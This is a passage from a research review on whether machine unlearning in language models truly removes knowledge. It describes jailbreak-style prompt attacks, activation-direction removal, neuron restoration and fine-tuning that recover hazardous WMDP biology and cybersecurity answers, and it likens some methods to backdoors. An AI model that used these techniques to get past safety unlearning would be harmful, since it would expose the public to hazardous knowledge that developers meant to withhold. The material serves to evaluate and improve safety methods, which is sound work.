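A second language model, the attacker, wrote the hostile prompts in eight styles, including assigning the tested model a role, claiming authority, imitating system instructions, rephrasing the question, and asking the model to continue a text. If a prompt failed, the attacker revised it and tried again. A third model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and gave it a leakage score from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

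| Method | Forget Quality | Average leak rate | Range across the eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |
| Original model | – | 87.5% | – |

Forget Quality measures how closely a model's behaviour on ordinary questions matches that of a model never trained on the two authors, with 1 as the best score. SimNPO scored almost 1, but its leak rate was only about 13 points below the original model's.

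Translation was far less effective. The researchers asked the four models the questions in seven languages and counted leaks in only 2.95% of 1,116 answers. They counted a leak when an answer shared enough words with the correct one, which could miss a right answer in Arabic or Hindi script if the reference was in English. They also didn't report how often the original model could answer in those languages. But translation also recovered little in Jang and colleagues' tests, and Che and colleagues dropped it from their main experiments because it consistently failed.

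### How much of the leak rate is real

Gupta and colleagues had a model that had never been trained on the two authors, because Forget Quality requires one. But they didn't attack it, so the leak rates can't be compared with how often such a model would give the same answers. This is a serious gap, since some of the answers are easy to guess. The paper's main example of a leak is the birthplace of an author whose surname is Al-Kuwaiti. The correct answer is Kuwait City, which a model never trained on that author might well have guessed.

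The judge also makes mistakes. To check it, one of the researchers read ten answers without knowing the method, the attack style or the judge's score, and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the model had invented an answer and the judge counted it as a leak. In one of these, the model said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored the answer 0.739. In the third, the model gave the right answer, but the judge scored it 0.190, just too low to count as a leak.

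Agreement in seven of ten cases is weak evidence about the judge's overall accuracy. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true agreement rate from about 40% to 90%, and the researchers chose these cases to cover a range of methods and scores. They describe the audit as a qualitative check.

They also cite a strong correlation (0.924) between the judge's scores and the number of words an answer shares with the correct one. This offers limited reassurance, because the false answer about the parents has almost the same wording as the true one apart from the two occupations, so a measure of shared words would make the same mistake as the judge.

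Some leaks in the audited answers, however, can't be guesses. NPO and AltPO models reproduced whole sentences about the authors almost word for word, including the name of a literary prize, so at least some of the knowledge had survived in those models.

The evidence is weaker for RMU, although it has the highest leak rate, at 84.3%. In two of its three audited answers, the model wrongly described a novelist as an expert on computer programming. The judge scored these answers 0.189 and 0.213, so only one counted as a leak. The third answer was partly correct, but most of the correct information was already in the question. We can't tell from three chosen cases how much of RMU's leak rate is false, but they are a good reason to doubt that it leaks more than the others.

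Retrying failed attacks makes false leaks more likely. Suppose the judge mistakes an invented answer for a leak 10% of the time. If the attacker gets five independent attempts and stops at the first success, the chance of a false leak is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%. A model never trained on the forgotten material would produce false leaks at a similar rate under the same attack, so subtracting its leak rate would correct for them.

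### When the attacker knows the answer

The Microsoft and Massachusetts study took its search procedure from *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which ran a much larger search. The attacker in *REBEL* tries up to 4,220 prompts per question, keeps the most promising and has a language model rewrite them. *REBEL* tested only unhardened models, and the attack succeeded on up to 60% of TOFU questions and up to 93% of a sample of 100 WMDP biology questions.

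The attacker knows the correct answer and searches separately for each question until the model gives it, so these percentages are not accuracies. On a four-choice question, a model that picked a letter at random for each new prompt would pick the correct one within ten prompts 94% of the time. Real models are less random than that, and the search succeeded on only 31% of questions for a model unlearned by gradient difference. But without a control, we can't tell how much of the 93% reflects knowledge. Luck is less of a problem on TOFU, where the model has to write out an answer, although the attacker could include hints from the correct answer in its prompts.

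*REBEL* is more persuasive in showing that one test poorly predicts another. On WMDP, NPO and SimNPO had almost the same accuracy before the attack and relearned at similar rates, but the attack succeeded on 60% of questions with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. On TOFU, it succeeded on 36% with NPO and 60% with SimNPO, so a developer who chose the safer method based on one benchmark would have picked the leakier one for the other.

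*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example of why a control is needed. Its attacks, which optimise input vectors instead of words, extracted the target text about as easily from models that had never trained on it as from models that had.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* tests whether a model with its Harry Potter component switched off leaks more of the books than a control model retrained without them. For each model, the researchers searched for the shortest prompt that would reproduce a passage, then divided the passage's length by the prompt's. A high ratio suggests memorisation, because a short prompt can't contain much of a long passage. The model being tested wasn't hardened, but the same comparison would work on one that was.

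### Why failing a prompt test tells more than passing one

Results for ELM give a rough estimate of how often a single test misses knowledge that remains in a model. Jang and colleagues tried ten rewordings on one version of ELM, and only the Hindi filler raised accuracy above 40%. A tester who had picked one of the ten at random would have had a 90% chance of missing the knowledge.

In general, a passed test changes the odds of removal against concealment as follows:

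$$\frac{P(\text{removed}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{concealed}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{removed})}{P(\text{concealed})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{removed})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{concealed})}.$$

Suppose that removal and concealment start out equally likely, that a model without the knowledge always resists a new prompt attack, and that a model concealing it resists 90% of the time. Resisting one attack then raises the probability of removal only from 50% to 53%. Resisting ten would raise it to 74% if the results were independent, but in Che and colleagues' experiments the correlations between the success of different prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, so a model that had resisted one was likely to resist the others too.

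A concealing model fails a test 10% of the time in this example. If a model without the knowledge would fail only 1% of the time, through a lucky guess or a judge's mistake, then one failure raises the probability of concealment from 50% to 91%. The strength of this inference depends on the 1% rate, which a never-trained control measures. If the control also failed 10% of the time, the model's failure would not be evidence of concealment.

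Better prompts can make passing a test stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that unlearning methods leaked more as prompts moved further from the standard test format, through paraphrases, new templates and jailbreaks. Its own method, which used the hostile prompts only for testing, leaked comparatively little, and the paper takes this as a sign that the method leaves less knowledge for particular prompts to draw out. That is a reasonable inference, but a style of prompt that wasn't tested might still extract the knowledge.

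*BLADE* (2026) introduces a method based on constrained optimisation and reports good resistance on TOFU to rewording, jailbreaks, optimised strings and attempts to detect the training data. The protection weakened once an attacker could fine-tune the model on the forgotten text. That text contains the answers, so the fine-tuning may have taught them afresh rather than exposed surviving knowledge that the prompts had missed.

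To show convincingly that a hardened model resists new prompts, a test would need an attacker that adapts to that model. Reusing prompts from attacks on other models isn't enough, because Gupta and colleagues found that the leakage scores of different unlearning methods on the same questions and attack styles were at most weakly correlated (0.29 or below). The hardened model would also have to remain fluent and leak no more than a control model never trained on the removed material, under the same search. TAR fails the fluency requirement, and neither Che and colleagues nor Jang and colleagues had such a control for RMU with LAT.

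## What probes and neuron studies find inside unlearned models

A model that resists every prompt may still compute the forgotten answer internally without outputting it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can check for this by reading the model's activations, or by undoing part of the unlearning and seeing whether the answers return. Most studies of this kind used unhardened models, and TAR is the only hardened method named in them.

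### How a probe is trained

Probes are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains them with an imaginary model of three neurons. A researcher has the model process cats in many contexts and averages the activations, which gives a point such as (0.8, 0, 0.35). The line from zero to that point is a direction, and activations far along it suggest that the model is processing something about cats.

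Researchers usually fit the direction to labelled examples. To look for forgotten biology, they could give the model each question with one candidate answer, record the activations $h$ at some layer, and label them 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong. They leave the model's weights alone and adjust only a vector $w$ and a number $b$, so that

$$P(\text{right}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

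matches the labels as closely as possible. The probe then takes a test on new questions, where its answer is the candidate with the highest score.

Testing the probe on new questions is essential. In models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, $h$ typically has 4,096 entries, so the probe has 4,097 numbers to adjust. That is generally enough to fit any labels, even random ones, on 1,000 questions with four candidates each. High accuracy on new questions shows that the activations contain something that separates right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show where that came from or whether the model uses it.

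### Two weaknesses and their controls

A probe can score above chance by learning the task itself, even if the model lacks the knowledge being tested. On the WMDP biology questions, where the longest answer is often the right one, a probe can learn to detect long answers in the activations of a model that knows no virology. Researchers can train the same probe on shuffled labels to check whether the training and test questions overlap. If the probe still beats chance on the test questions, they do. This check won't detect the longest-answer shortcut, because the shortcut also works on new questions. To detect it, researchers need to train the same kind of probe on a never-trained control. If the probe scores 60% on the unlearned model and 58% on the control, there is almost no evidence of surviving knowledge.

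The other weakness is that a probe may detect information that the model can't use. The later layers might not use the direction the probe found, or the probe might combine pieces of information that the model never combines. To test for this, researchers can push the activations along the probe's direction, or remove that direction, and check whether the model's answers change. They can also restore the parts that unlearning altered and check whether the model answers correctly again without a probe.

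Information that a probe finds but the model can't use is still evidence that unlearning didn't remove the knowledge. It matters less for safety, because a probe that picks the right answer from four options needs someone to supply the options, and an attacker looking for instructions doesn't have those options.

A failed probe is weak evidence too, partly because a different classifier might succeed, as Elazar and Goldberg found with tweets. Another reason is that probes read activations, while a model stores its knowledge in weights. If unlearning disrupts the calculation before the model reaches an answer, the activations never contain that answer, even when the weights that would have produced it are intact. Something like this seems to happen in RMU.

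### Clearing the noise from RMU

In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) studied the effect of removing the random direction that RMU adds to activations on forget text, using the public, unhardened RMU version of Zephyr-7B. On hazardous prompts, the model's activations grew sharply at layer 8, the layer that RMU's training had targeted. Arditi and Chughtai describe the added activation as "junk" that floods the network and makes the output incoherent.

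To find the junk, they ran the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous prompts and averaged the activations of each at the last token. With $\hat r$ for the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, they replaced every activation $h$ with

$$h' = h-(h\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

This deletes only the part of $h$ along $\hat r$. They found one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and removed both at every layer.

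Deleting the junk direction does little harm to everything else because it barely changes the rest of the activation. By a rough calculation, a vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically has only about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1/64, of its length along any random direction.

Removing the directions made the model coherent again and closed about 71% of the gap to the original model in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Its coherence recovered more fully than its knowledge. On a question about a mutation that makes influenza resistant to an antiviral drug, the original model named one, the RMU model produced mostly blank lines, and the repaired model replied fluently that no such mutation was known.

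Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU has a shallow effect, which they could undo, and a deeper one, which left some knowledge inaccessible even without the junk. They suspected that RMU had repurposed neurons that once helped with hazardous topics, so that these neurons now contributed to the junk instead. Their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

### What a better attack recovered

A stronger attack recovered biology knowledge that RMU had appeared to unlearn deeply. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used a separate direction for each layer instead of the same one throughout. The single direction raised RMU's biology score to 54.2%. Separate directions raised it to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, without changing general knowledge.

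Removing a direction can only delete information, and the attack removed the same directions for every question, so it can't have supplied hundreds of answers. Recovering answers this way is therefore stronger evidence that the model still had the knowledge than recovering them by fine-tuning on forget text.

Łucki and colleagues applied several such attacks to three unhardened models: one unlearned with RMU, one unlearned with NPO plus a retain term, and one given ordinary refusal training with DPO. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

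| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from inner layers | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing a direction at each layer | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | – | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Optimised text before the question | – | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

The inner-layer test used the Logit Lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into word scores with the model's own output step, skipping the remaining layers. It involves no training, so it can't learn the task itself, but it misses anything the model stores in a form that the output step can't decode.

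On RMU, the Logit Lens stayed near chance at every layer, but the same model recovered completely once the directions were removed. The Logit Lens result alone would have wrongly suggested that the knowledge was gone. This is probably because RMU disrupts the network at layer 8, while correct answers in the original Zephyr only become readable at about layer 19. The disrupted model never forms a readable answer, but its later layers still hold what they need to produce one.

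The weight-deletion test supports the same reading. Łucki and colleagues deleted the 0.9% of RMU's weights that mattered for forget text but not for general questions, and the biology score rose by 24 points. A model can't gain facts by losing weights, so the deleted weights must have been blocking knowledge the model still had. Fine-tuning on just ten examples from the retain set recovered even more, bringing RMU's score back to 61.6%.

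The case is much weaker for NPO. None of the attacks in the table raised its score above 46.0%, which is what choosing the longest answer would score. The attacks may have revived some general skill at multiple-choice tests instead of knowledge of biology. Łucki and colleagues didn't attack a never-trained control, so their results can't separate these two explanations. Removing the directions also cut NPO's general-knowledge score from 52.1% to 45.6%. RMU's 64.7% is too high to be explained by guessing tricks.

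### Other methods, other models

Outside Zephyr, removing directions restores scores more for some unlearning methods than for others. In a 2026 replication on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which originally scored 73.2% in biology, it raised the score from 28.0% to 53.9% after RMU, from 26.6% to 56.4% after NPO, and from 34.9% to only 42.1% after a method that teaches the model to say it doesn't know. Gradient difference showed no confirmed recovery. None of these unlearning methods trains against an attacker. Removing random directions had no significant effect, so the recovery depends on which directions are removed.

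The replication also examined small samples of the models' text, which make the percentages look less impressive. The NPO model produced incoherent text on every subject both before and after the intervention, so its higher score may not mean that it regained usable knowledge. For RMU, only about 40% of the answers that changed after the intervention came with reasoning that supported the correct choice. But the figure was only 63% for questions the RMU model had answered correctly all along, so a good deal of the poor reasoning was already there.

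The same work tested whether unlearned models simply refuse to answer. It isolated a clean refusal direction in only one checkpoint, a variant of RMU. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but recovered no biology knowledge. Unlearning can evidently hide knowledge by some means other than refusal.

Probes have also succeeded on code models. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) tests four unlearning recipes meant to stop a model from writing outdated calls to software libraries. None of the recipes is described as hardened. The paper's benchmark, CodeUnlearn-Bench, has six kinds of test, ranging from direct prompts to probes at every layer. At every checkpoint, linear probes could tell outdated calls from current ones about as well as they could in the original model.

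This result needs a never-trained control, because a probe may be able to sort old calls from new ones by their names or by the surrounding code. A model that has learned to avoid outdated calls also has to recognise them, so recognition alone doesn't show that it could still write them. The paper partly addresses this second point, since a small amount of fine-tuning made the models write the outdated calls again, in two model families and with two libraries.

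### Twenty-three models that seemed to have forgotten

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, is the most detailed look inside unlearned models so far. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) that had gone through unlearning on WMDP's 1,987-question cybersecurity section.

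Shone and Dunlap dropped the standard test's answer letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, according to the news site Infobae, the correct text still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Some checkpoints had scored close to 25% on the standard test.

Jang and colleagues had found little hidden knowledge in output scores, but they looked at the scores for the four answer letters. To pick the right letter, a model has to work out the answer and then match it to its letter, and unlearning can break either step. Comparing the answer texts instead removes the second step.

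Being among the 14 doesn't prove that a model conceals knowledge. The threshold is half of the questions, and a model that never learned the subject could score closer to that than the usual 25% guessing rate suggests. Suppose the original model answers 46 of 100 questions correctly, and the wording gives away the answer to 10 of those 46. A fluent model with no knowledge of cybersecurity would get those 10, plus about a quarter of the other 36 by luck, for a score of 19 out of 46, or 41%. A checkpoint at 51% would then be only weak evidence of surviving knowledge, while one at 80% would be hard to explain without it.

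The count can also err in the other direction, because a checkpoint that fails the text test may still hold the knowledge. For example, two methods called K-FADE and CUT shift the model's activations in one overall direction on cybersecurity questions. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, removing only that shift raised the share of correct answers ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%. Both methods scored below 50% before the shift was removed, so they apparently wouldn't have counted among the 14.

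### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap traced the low scores to individual neurons. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of them. A neuron reads the current activations, fires with some strength, and adds a fixed vector to the running total that passes from layer to layer. If neuron $i$ fires with strength $a_i(h)$ and its vector is $w_i$, the layer adds

$$\Delta h=\sum_i a_i(h)\,w_i.$$

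Unlearning can change when a neuron fires or what it writes. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons, because the same one often responds to unrelated topics. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap argue that neurons are easier to interpret by looking at what they write. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and it adds the word "John" in both cases.

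They found two mechanisms in the unlearned checkpoints. The methods with the best results on the standard test work like a backdoor triggered by cybersecurity text. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text and stay weak on everything else. Their output disrupts the calculation of the answer and closely resembles the junk that Arditi and Chughtai found in RMU.

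With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, by contrast, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it just before the output. 新智元 reports that the neurons involved were already active on all kinds of text, and that unlearning strengthened them by 3 to 50 times in most of these methods and by up to several hundred times in TAR. Unlearning therefore also damages the model's performance on ordinary text.

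A calculation shows how strong neurons could hide an answer without erasing it. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before producing the output. Suppose the correct letter leads the others by 5 points in the raw scores, which makes it about 150 times as likely as each of them. If late neurons add a vector 100 times as long as everything else, rescaling shrinks that lead to about 0.05. If the added vector favours B, the model will answer B nearly every time and score about 25%. The correct answer's small lead remains, and anyone who subtracts the added vector can recover the answer.

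The backdoor-like methods may do best on the standard test because the WMDP questions cover many things that no document in the forget set covers. A method that erased only the facts in those documents would leave the model able to answer the other questions, so it would score poorly at unlearning. A backdoor-like method can make the model fail on the whole subject by detecting the subject and disrupting whatever follows. Shone and Dunlap suggest that a method that erased the hazardous information might look worse on today's tests, and that a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge that nobody put in the forget set. They favour isolating such knowledge during training.

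### Restoring a few dozen neurons

If unlearning hides answers behind a few overactive neurons, resetting those neurons should bring the answers back. Shone and Dunlap tested this and found that, in some checkpoints, restoring a few dozen of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some suppressed answers rank first again. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

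The comparison with random neurons shows that location matters, but it doesn't by itself prove that unlearning concealed the facts. The restored neurons come from the original model, so restoring them would also have put the facts back if unlearning had erased them from those neurons.

The companion post makes that explanation unlikely. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons one after another until the model got a fact wrong, which took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts. Since knowledge of a single fact is usually spread over that many neurons, a few dozen are unlikely to have stored the answers to a large set of cybersecurity questions, but they could easily have blocked those answers. Something like the toy model's shared gate best explains the recovered answers, at least in these checkpoints, although the 18 facts weren't about cybersecurity and the recovery was only partial.

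Those experiments also suggest what real loss of knowledge might look like. When Shone and Dunlap disabled the neurons that help recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez, a mistake that a reader with a vague idea of Latin American literature might make. Gibberish, refusals and giving the same letter for every question are weaker evidence of removal.

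Another part of the study gives some reason to trust the method. Shone and Dunlap asked an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, to find hidden behaviours in 58 fine-tuned models, including some that gave hints about a secret word but never revealed it. With access only to the models' outputs, the auditor was right 40% of the time. Tools that pushed each model along the main directions of its fine-tuning raised this to 61%, and neuron readings raised it to 75%. But Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, and the behaviours came from fine-tuning, not unlearning. The result therefore shows only that neuron readings can reveal things that can't be found from outputs alone.

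The unlearning results come from public research checkpoints, not Anthropic's commercial systems, and the study didn't measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack. The experiments also don't prove that complete removal is impossible, as the business magazine Inc. Russia points out.

### What carries over to hardened models

TAR's checkpoint seems to compute answers in its middle layers, which is the most direct internal evidence about any hardened model. A model that had lost the knowledge couldn't compute the answer at any layer, unless the wording gave it away. The finding also fits the severe damage to TAR's conversation, since strengthening neurons that are active on all text would damage conversation on every subject.

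But the evidence is limited. It comes from one method in one subject, and the answer only "seems" to form in the middle layers. The figure of 14 out of 23 pools hardened and unhardened methods, so it isn't a rate for hardened ones. Infobae attributes the neuron restoration to some of the models without saying that TAR was among them, so its report doesn't show that resetting a few dozen neurons undoes TAR. Łucki and colleagues mention TAR only to say that it stops some fine-tuning attacks and not others.

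Probe and neuron studies provide evidence about models hardened against latent perturbations only by analogy with other models. The analogy is closest for RMU with LAT, where the latent attacks are applied just before the layer that RMU scrambles. Removing the junk that RMU adds happens after that layer and changes the activations by as much as RMU did, which may be far more than any perturbation in training. The hardening objective doesn't require the model to withstand this change. Che and colleagues' strongest attack on such a model recovered most of its score, but that doesn't show whether a single direction was responsible.

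The late suppression in gradient ascent and NPO raises a similar worry about LAU, which hardens both methods by perturbing layer 4. If neurons near the output suppress the answer regardless of what earlier layers do, they will also suppress it under most perturbations at layer 4. Training could then meet the hardened objective by strengthening those neurons without removing the knowledge. But neurons that fire on all text also harm ordinary answers, which the retain loss penalises, so hardening might still favour erasure. Shone and Dunlap's tests could settle this if somebody ran them on LAU's models and on a never-trained control.

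The models from O'Brien and colleagues would suit such a test especially well, because they include a hardened model and filtered ones that can serve as controls. If removing a direction or resetting neurons raised the hardened model's score well above the filtered models' scores under the same kinds of intervention, that result would show that latent training had left the knowledge in place.

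## How quickly further training brings the knowledge back

To find hidden knowledge with a probe or by resetting neurons, a tester has to know roughly where in the model to look. Fine-tuning doesn't require this, because when the tester trains the unlearned model a little further, gradient descent changes whatever is blocking the answers. Researchers call it relearning when further training brings back forgotten knowledge.

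The speed of relearning is the simplest evidence of whether unlearning removed knowledge or concealed it. Suppose an unlearned model reaches 60% on the WMDP biology questions after 20 steps of training on virology papers, while a control that never learned the subject needs 2,000. The unlearned model must have kept something that makes the subject easier to learn. What it kept may be less than the facts themselves, as with the models that relearned Korean. Slow relearning is weak evidence of removal, because methods like TAR can make a model hard to train.

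The evidence that knowledge was concealed is stronger when a model regains facts that the new training text doesn't contain. For example, if training on the dates of some events brings back the dates of others, the model must have kept those other dates.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger built their test on this idea. They divide a set of facts into a part $T$, which the attacker has, and a part $V$, which the attacker wants. The developer unlearns both parts, the attacker fine-tunes the resulting model on $T$, and the test measures accuracy on $V$:

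$$\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big).$$

This only works if nobody could infer the facts in $V$ from those in $T$. Deeb and Roger used the years of major twentieth-century events, a version of WMDP without duplicates or questions that test skills, and MMLU questions from subjects with little in common. They trained on four groups of 157 questions and tested on a fifth group. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of stating it.

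The tests covered gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mostly on Llama-3-8B. None of these methods trains against an attacker, so the results are a baseline for judging hardened methods. After retraining, all three unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model retrained in the same way. If the retrained original scored 64%, a model at 88% of that would score about 56%. After subtracting chance accuracy from both, the recovery ratio would be 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

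Stronger unlearning did little to stop retraining from recovering the knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the questions the model was supposed to still answer correctly fell to 25%, but retraining still restored high accuracy on the unlearned dates.

The result was different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before they could unlearn them. After retraining, the models unlearned by gradient difference and by training on wrong answers had less than 35% of the original's accuracy, although RMU's figure was again high. If the original answered nearly every question, guessing would score about 25% on this scale. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%. So gradient difference and training on wrong answers, neither of which was hardened, may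 have come close to removing these facts.

This weakens some of the best evidence for hardening. AGT^AO came closest of the hardened methods to matching a never-trained model, but it did so on TOFU, a set of fictitious biographies that models also learn by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on facts learned this way may overestimate how well unlearning works on knowledge from pretraining. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but their warning applies to any hardened method whose main success is on TOFU.

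### Relearning from public text

Because an attacker may not have any of the forget set, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* whether loosely related public text could bring the knowledge back. They attacked only unhardened methods.

For hazardous knowledge, the researchers chose 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same topics, and had a GPT model turn these into paragraphs of general background. They checked that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. After fine-tuning the unlearned models on this text, they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer choices, and a language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. In one comparison, the score of a model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2.

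They also tested Zephyr-7B after unlearning it with LoRA, a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | Share of the lost score regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 | 83% |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 | 85% |
| NPO | 1.00 | 5.08 | 83% |

The original model scored 5.92. These figures probably overstate how much knowledge came back. Gradient ascent can reduce a model to gibberish, which earns the lowest grade, and almost any further training on sensible English should make the replies more fluent and relevant. A fluent model that knows no virology might get a middling grade, so we can't tell from the grades alone whether a model has recovered knowledge or just writes better.

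Hu and colleagues' tests with exact wording are more convincing, because Rowling's sentences can't be worked out from general facts about her characters. They had a model memorise an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, unlearned it, and retrained the model on such facts. The model then completed passages from the excerpt much more accurately, particularly after unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO.

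In another test, they made a model forget ten fictitious authors from TOFU, then retrained it on text that left out one chosen book by each author. After light unlearning, the retrained model recovered the missing titles more than 70% of the time. More unlearning made recovery harder, and retraining for more than 40 steps made recovery worse. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding that unlearning can remove facts more thoroughly when the model learned them through fine-tuning.

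To explain these results, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, then made it forget the lists. They retrained it only on text that stopped at "Anthony". By the 17th step of retraining, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" every time if the pair had appeared seven times in each list, but never if it had appeared once. They propose that unlearning makes each word less likely but leaves the associations between words in place, so restoring one word helps restore the next.

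Recovery also depended on the text used for retraining. Retraining on lists of female names recovered the pair 20% of the time and retraining on gibberish 9%, compared with 0% without retraining. An attack may therefore fail only because the attacker's text was not closely enough related to the forgotten fact.

The result can depend heavily on the test. Hu and colleagues easily restored the ability of a model unlearned with RMU to answer multiple-choice questions about the forgotten material, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences about that material again.

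### Retraining hardened models

If hardening removes knowledge, hardened models should resist retraining better. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained models on two examples from the forget set, and the ones hardened with latent adversarial training (LAT) scored lower afterward in all four comparisons, which covered two methods and two subjects. However, each difference was less than twice its standard error.

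However, the hardened models also scored lower before retraining. On the cybersecurity questions, retraining raised plain RMU from 28.4% to 35.0% and RMU with LAT from 24.4% to 31.0%, a gain of 6.6 points for each. In biology, the hardened gradient-ascent model gained 28.5 points and the unhardened one 25.6, though the unhardened one had no more to regain because it had reached the original model's score. LAT lowered scores both before and after retraining, but these figures provide no evidence that it slowed relearning.

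The attack was also very small, with at most 20 steps on the same two examples. Che and colleagues used stronger attacks on activations and weights. In biology, the best attack on each model reached a recovery ratio of 87% for RMU with LAT, but only 24% for TAR.

Che and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even defences built to withstand tampering "can be easily undone". They report that Qi and colleagues (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. That description fits the result for RMU with LAT better than the result for TAR. But TAR's low score isn't good evidence of removal either, because the method damages the model's fluency.

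*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports results from Deeb and Roger's test for the sharpness-aware version of NPO, which trains against one small adversarial change to the weights. The test used Llama-3.1-8B and a filtered set of WMDP questions, with accuracy measured as the average probability given to the right answer. In cybersecurity, the original model scored 57.6%. After unlearning and retraining, plain NPO scored 57.1% and the hardened version 57.7%. In biology, the original model scored 64.0%, and after unlearning and retraining, plain NPO scored 66.7% and the hardened version 61.9%.

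This is close to complete recovery, and hardening made almost no difference in cybersecurity. The paper proposes a competing method, and its tests may not have used the best settings for this one. But Lee and colleagues also found that the method's protection weakened under longer attacks. Training on four-fifths of the facts for 100 passes can move the weights much further than the small change the model was trained to withstand.

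### Which changes to the attack mattered

The kind of attack, as well as its length, can determine whether a hardened model fails. Tamirisa and colleagues describe TAR as the first method to stay robust under the attacks they considered, but it was weaker against parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It withstood fine-tuning on harmless text followed by hazardous text only after they added that sequence to its training.

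Recovery also depends on the attacker's training text, which doesn't have to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking with LAT by training on Wikipedia, and Łucki and colleagues restored an unhardened RMU model with ten examples from its retain set. A defence designed only to resist training on dangerous material may therefore fail when a customer fine-tunes the model for an ordinary purpose.

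An attack that fails with one set of training settings may succeed with another. Deeb and Roger tried to restore the knowledge of a model protected by RepNoise, a method that scrambles harmful representations so that fine-tuning can't easily bring them back. RepNoise has the same purpose as TAR but doesn't train against a simulated attacker. When they searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than usual, retraining recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model did. They didn't test TAR, but they expect an extensive search to expose any knowledge that such methods leave in the weights.

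Attackers can easily run such a search, because each failed attempt uses only some computing time and they can start again from a fresh copy of the model. A developer who hardens a model has to cover all these variations in advance, and simulating each one during training takes a lot of computing time.

### Leaving shared knowledge alone

The unlearning methods that best resist retraining don't train against an attacker. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that unlearning is easy to reverse because it damages general knowledge that many facts share. They calculated the change that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France, and found that it would do 84% as much damage to the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Unlearning can make "Paris" a less likely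 answer by damaging the model's knowledge of what a capital is, while leaving the fact about France in place.

An attacker can repair that kind of damage by training the model on other facts. For example, training on the capitals of Italy and Spain restores the general idea of a capital, which also brings back the answer about France. This would explain why Deeb and Roger could restore facts that weren't in their retraining data.

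CIR tries to leave the shared part alone. When a layer multiplies its input $a$ by a weight matrix $W$, ordinary training changes the matrix by $-\eta\, g\, a^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output and $\eta$ sets the step size. CIR first removes the most common patterns from both vectors:

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(P_g\, g)(P_a\, a)^{\top}.$$

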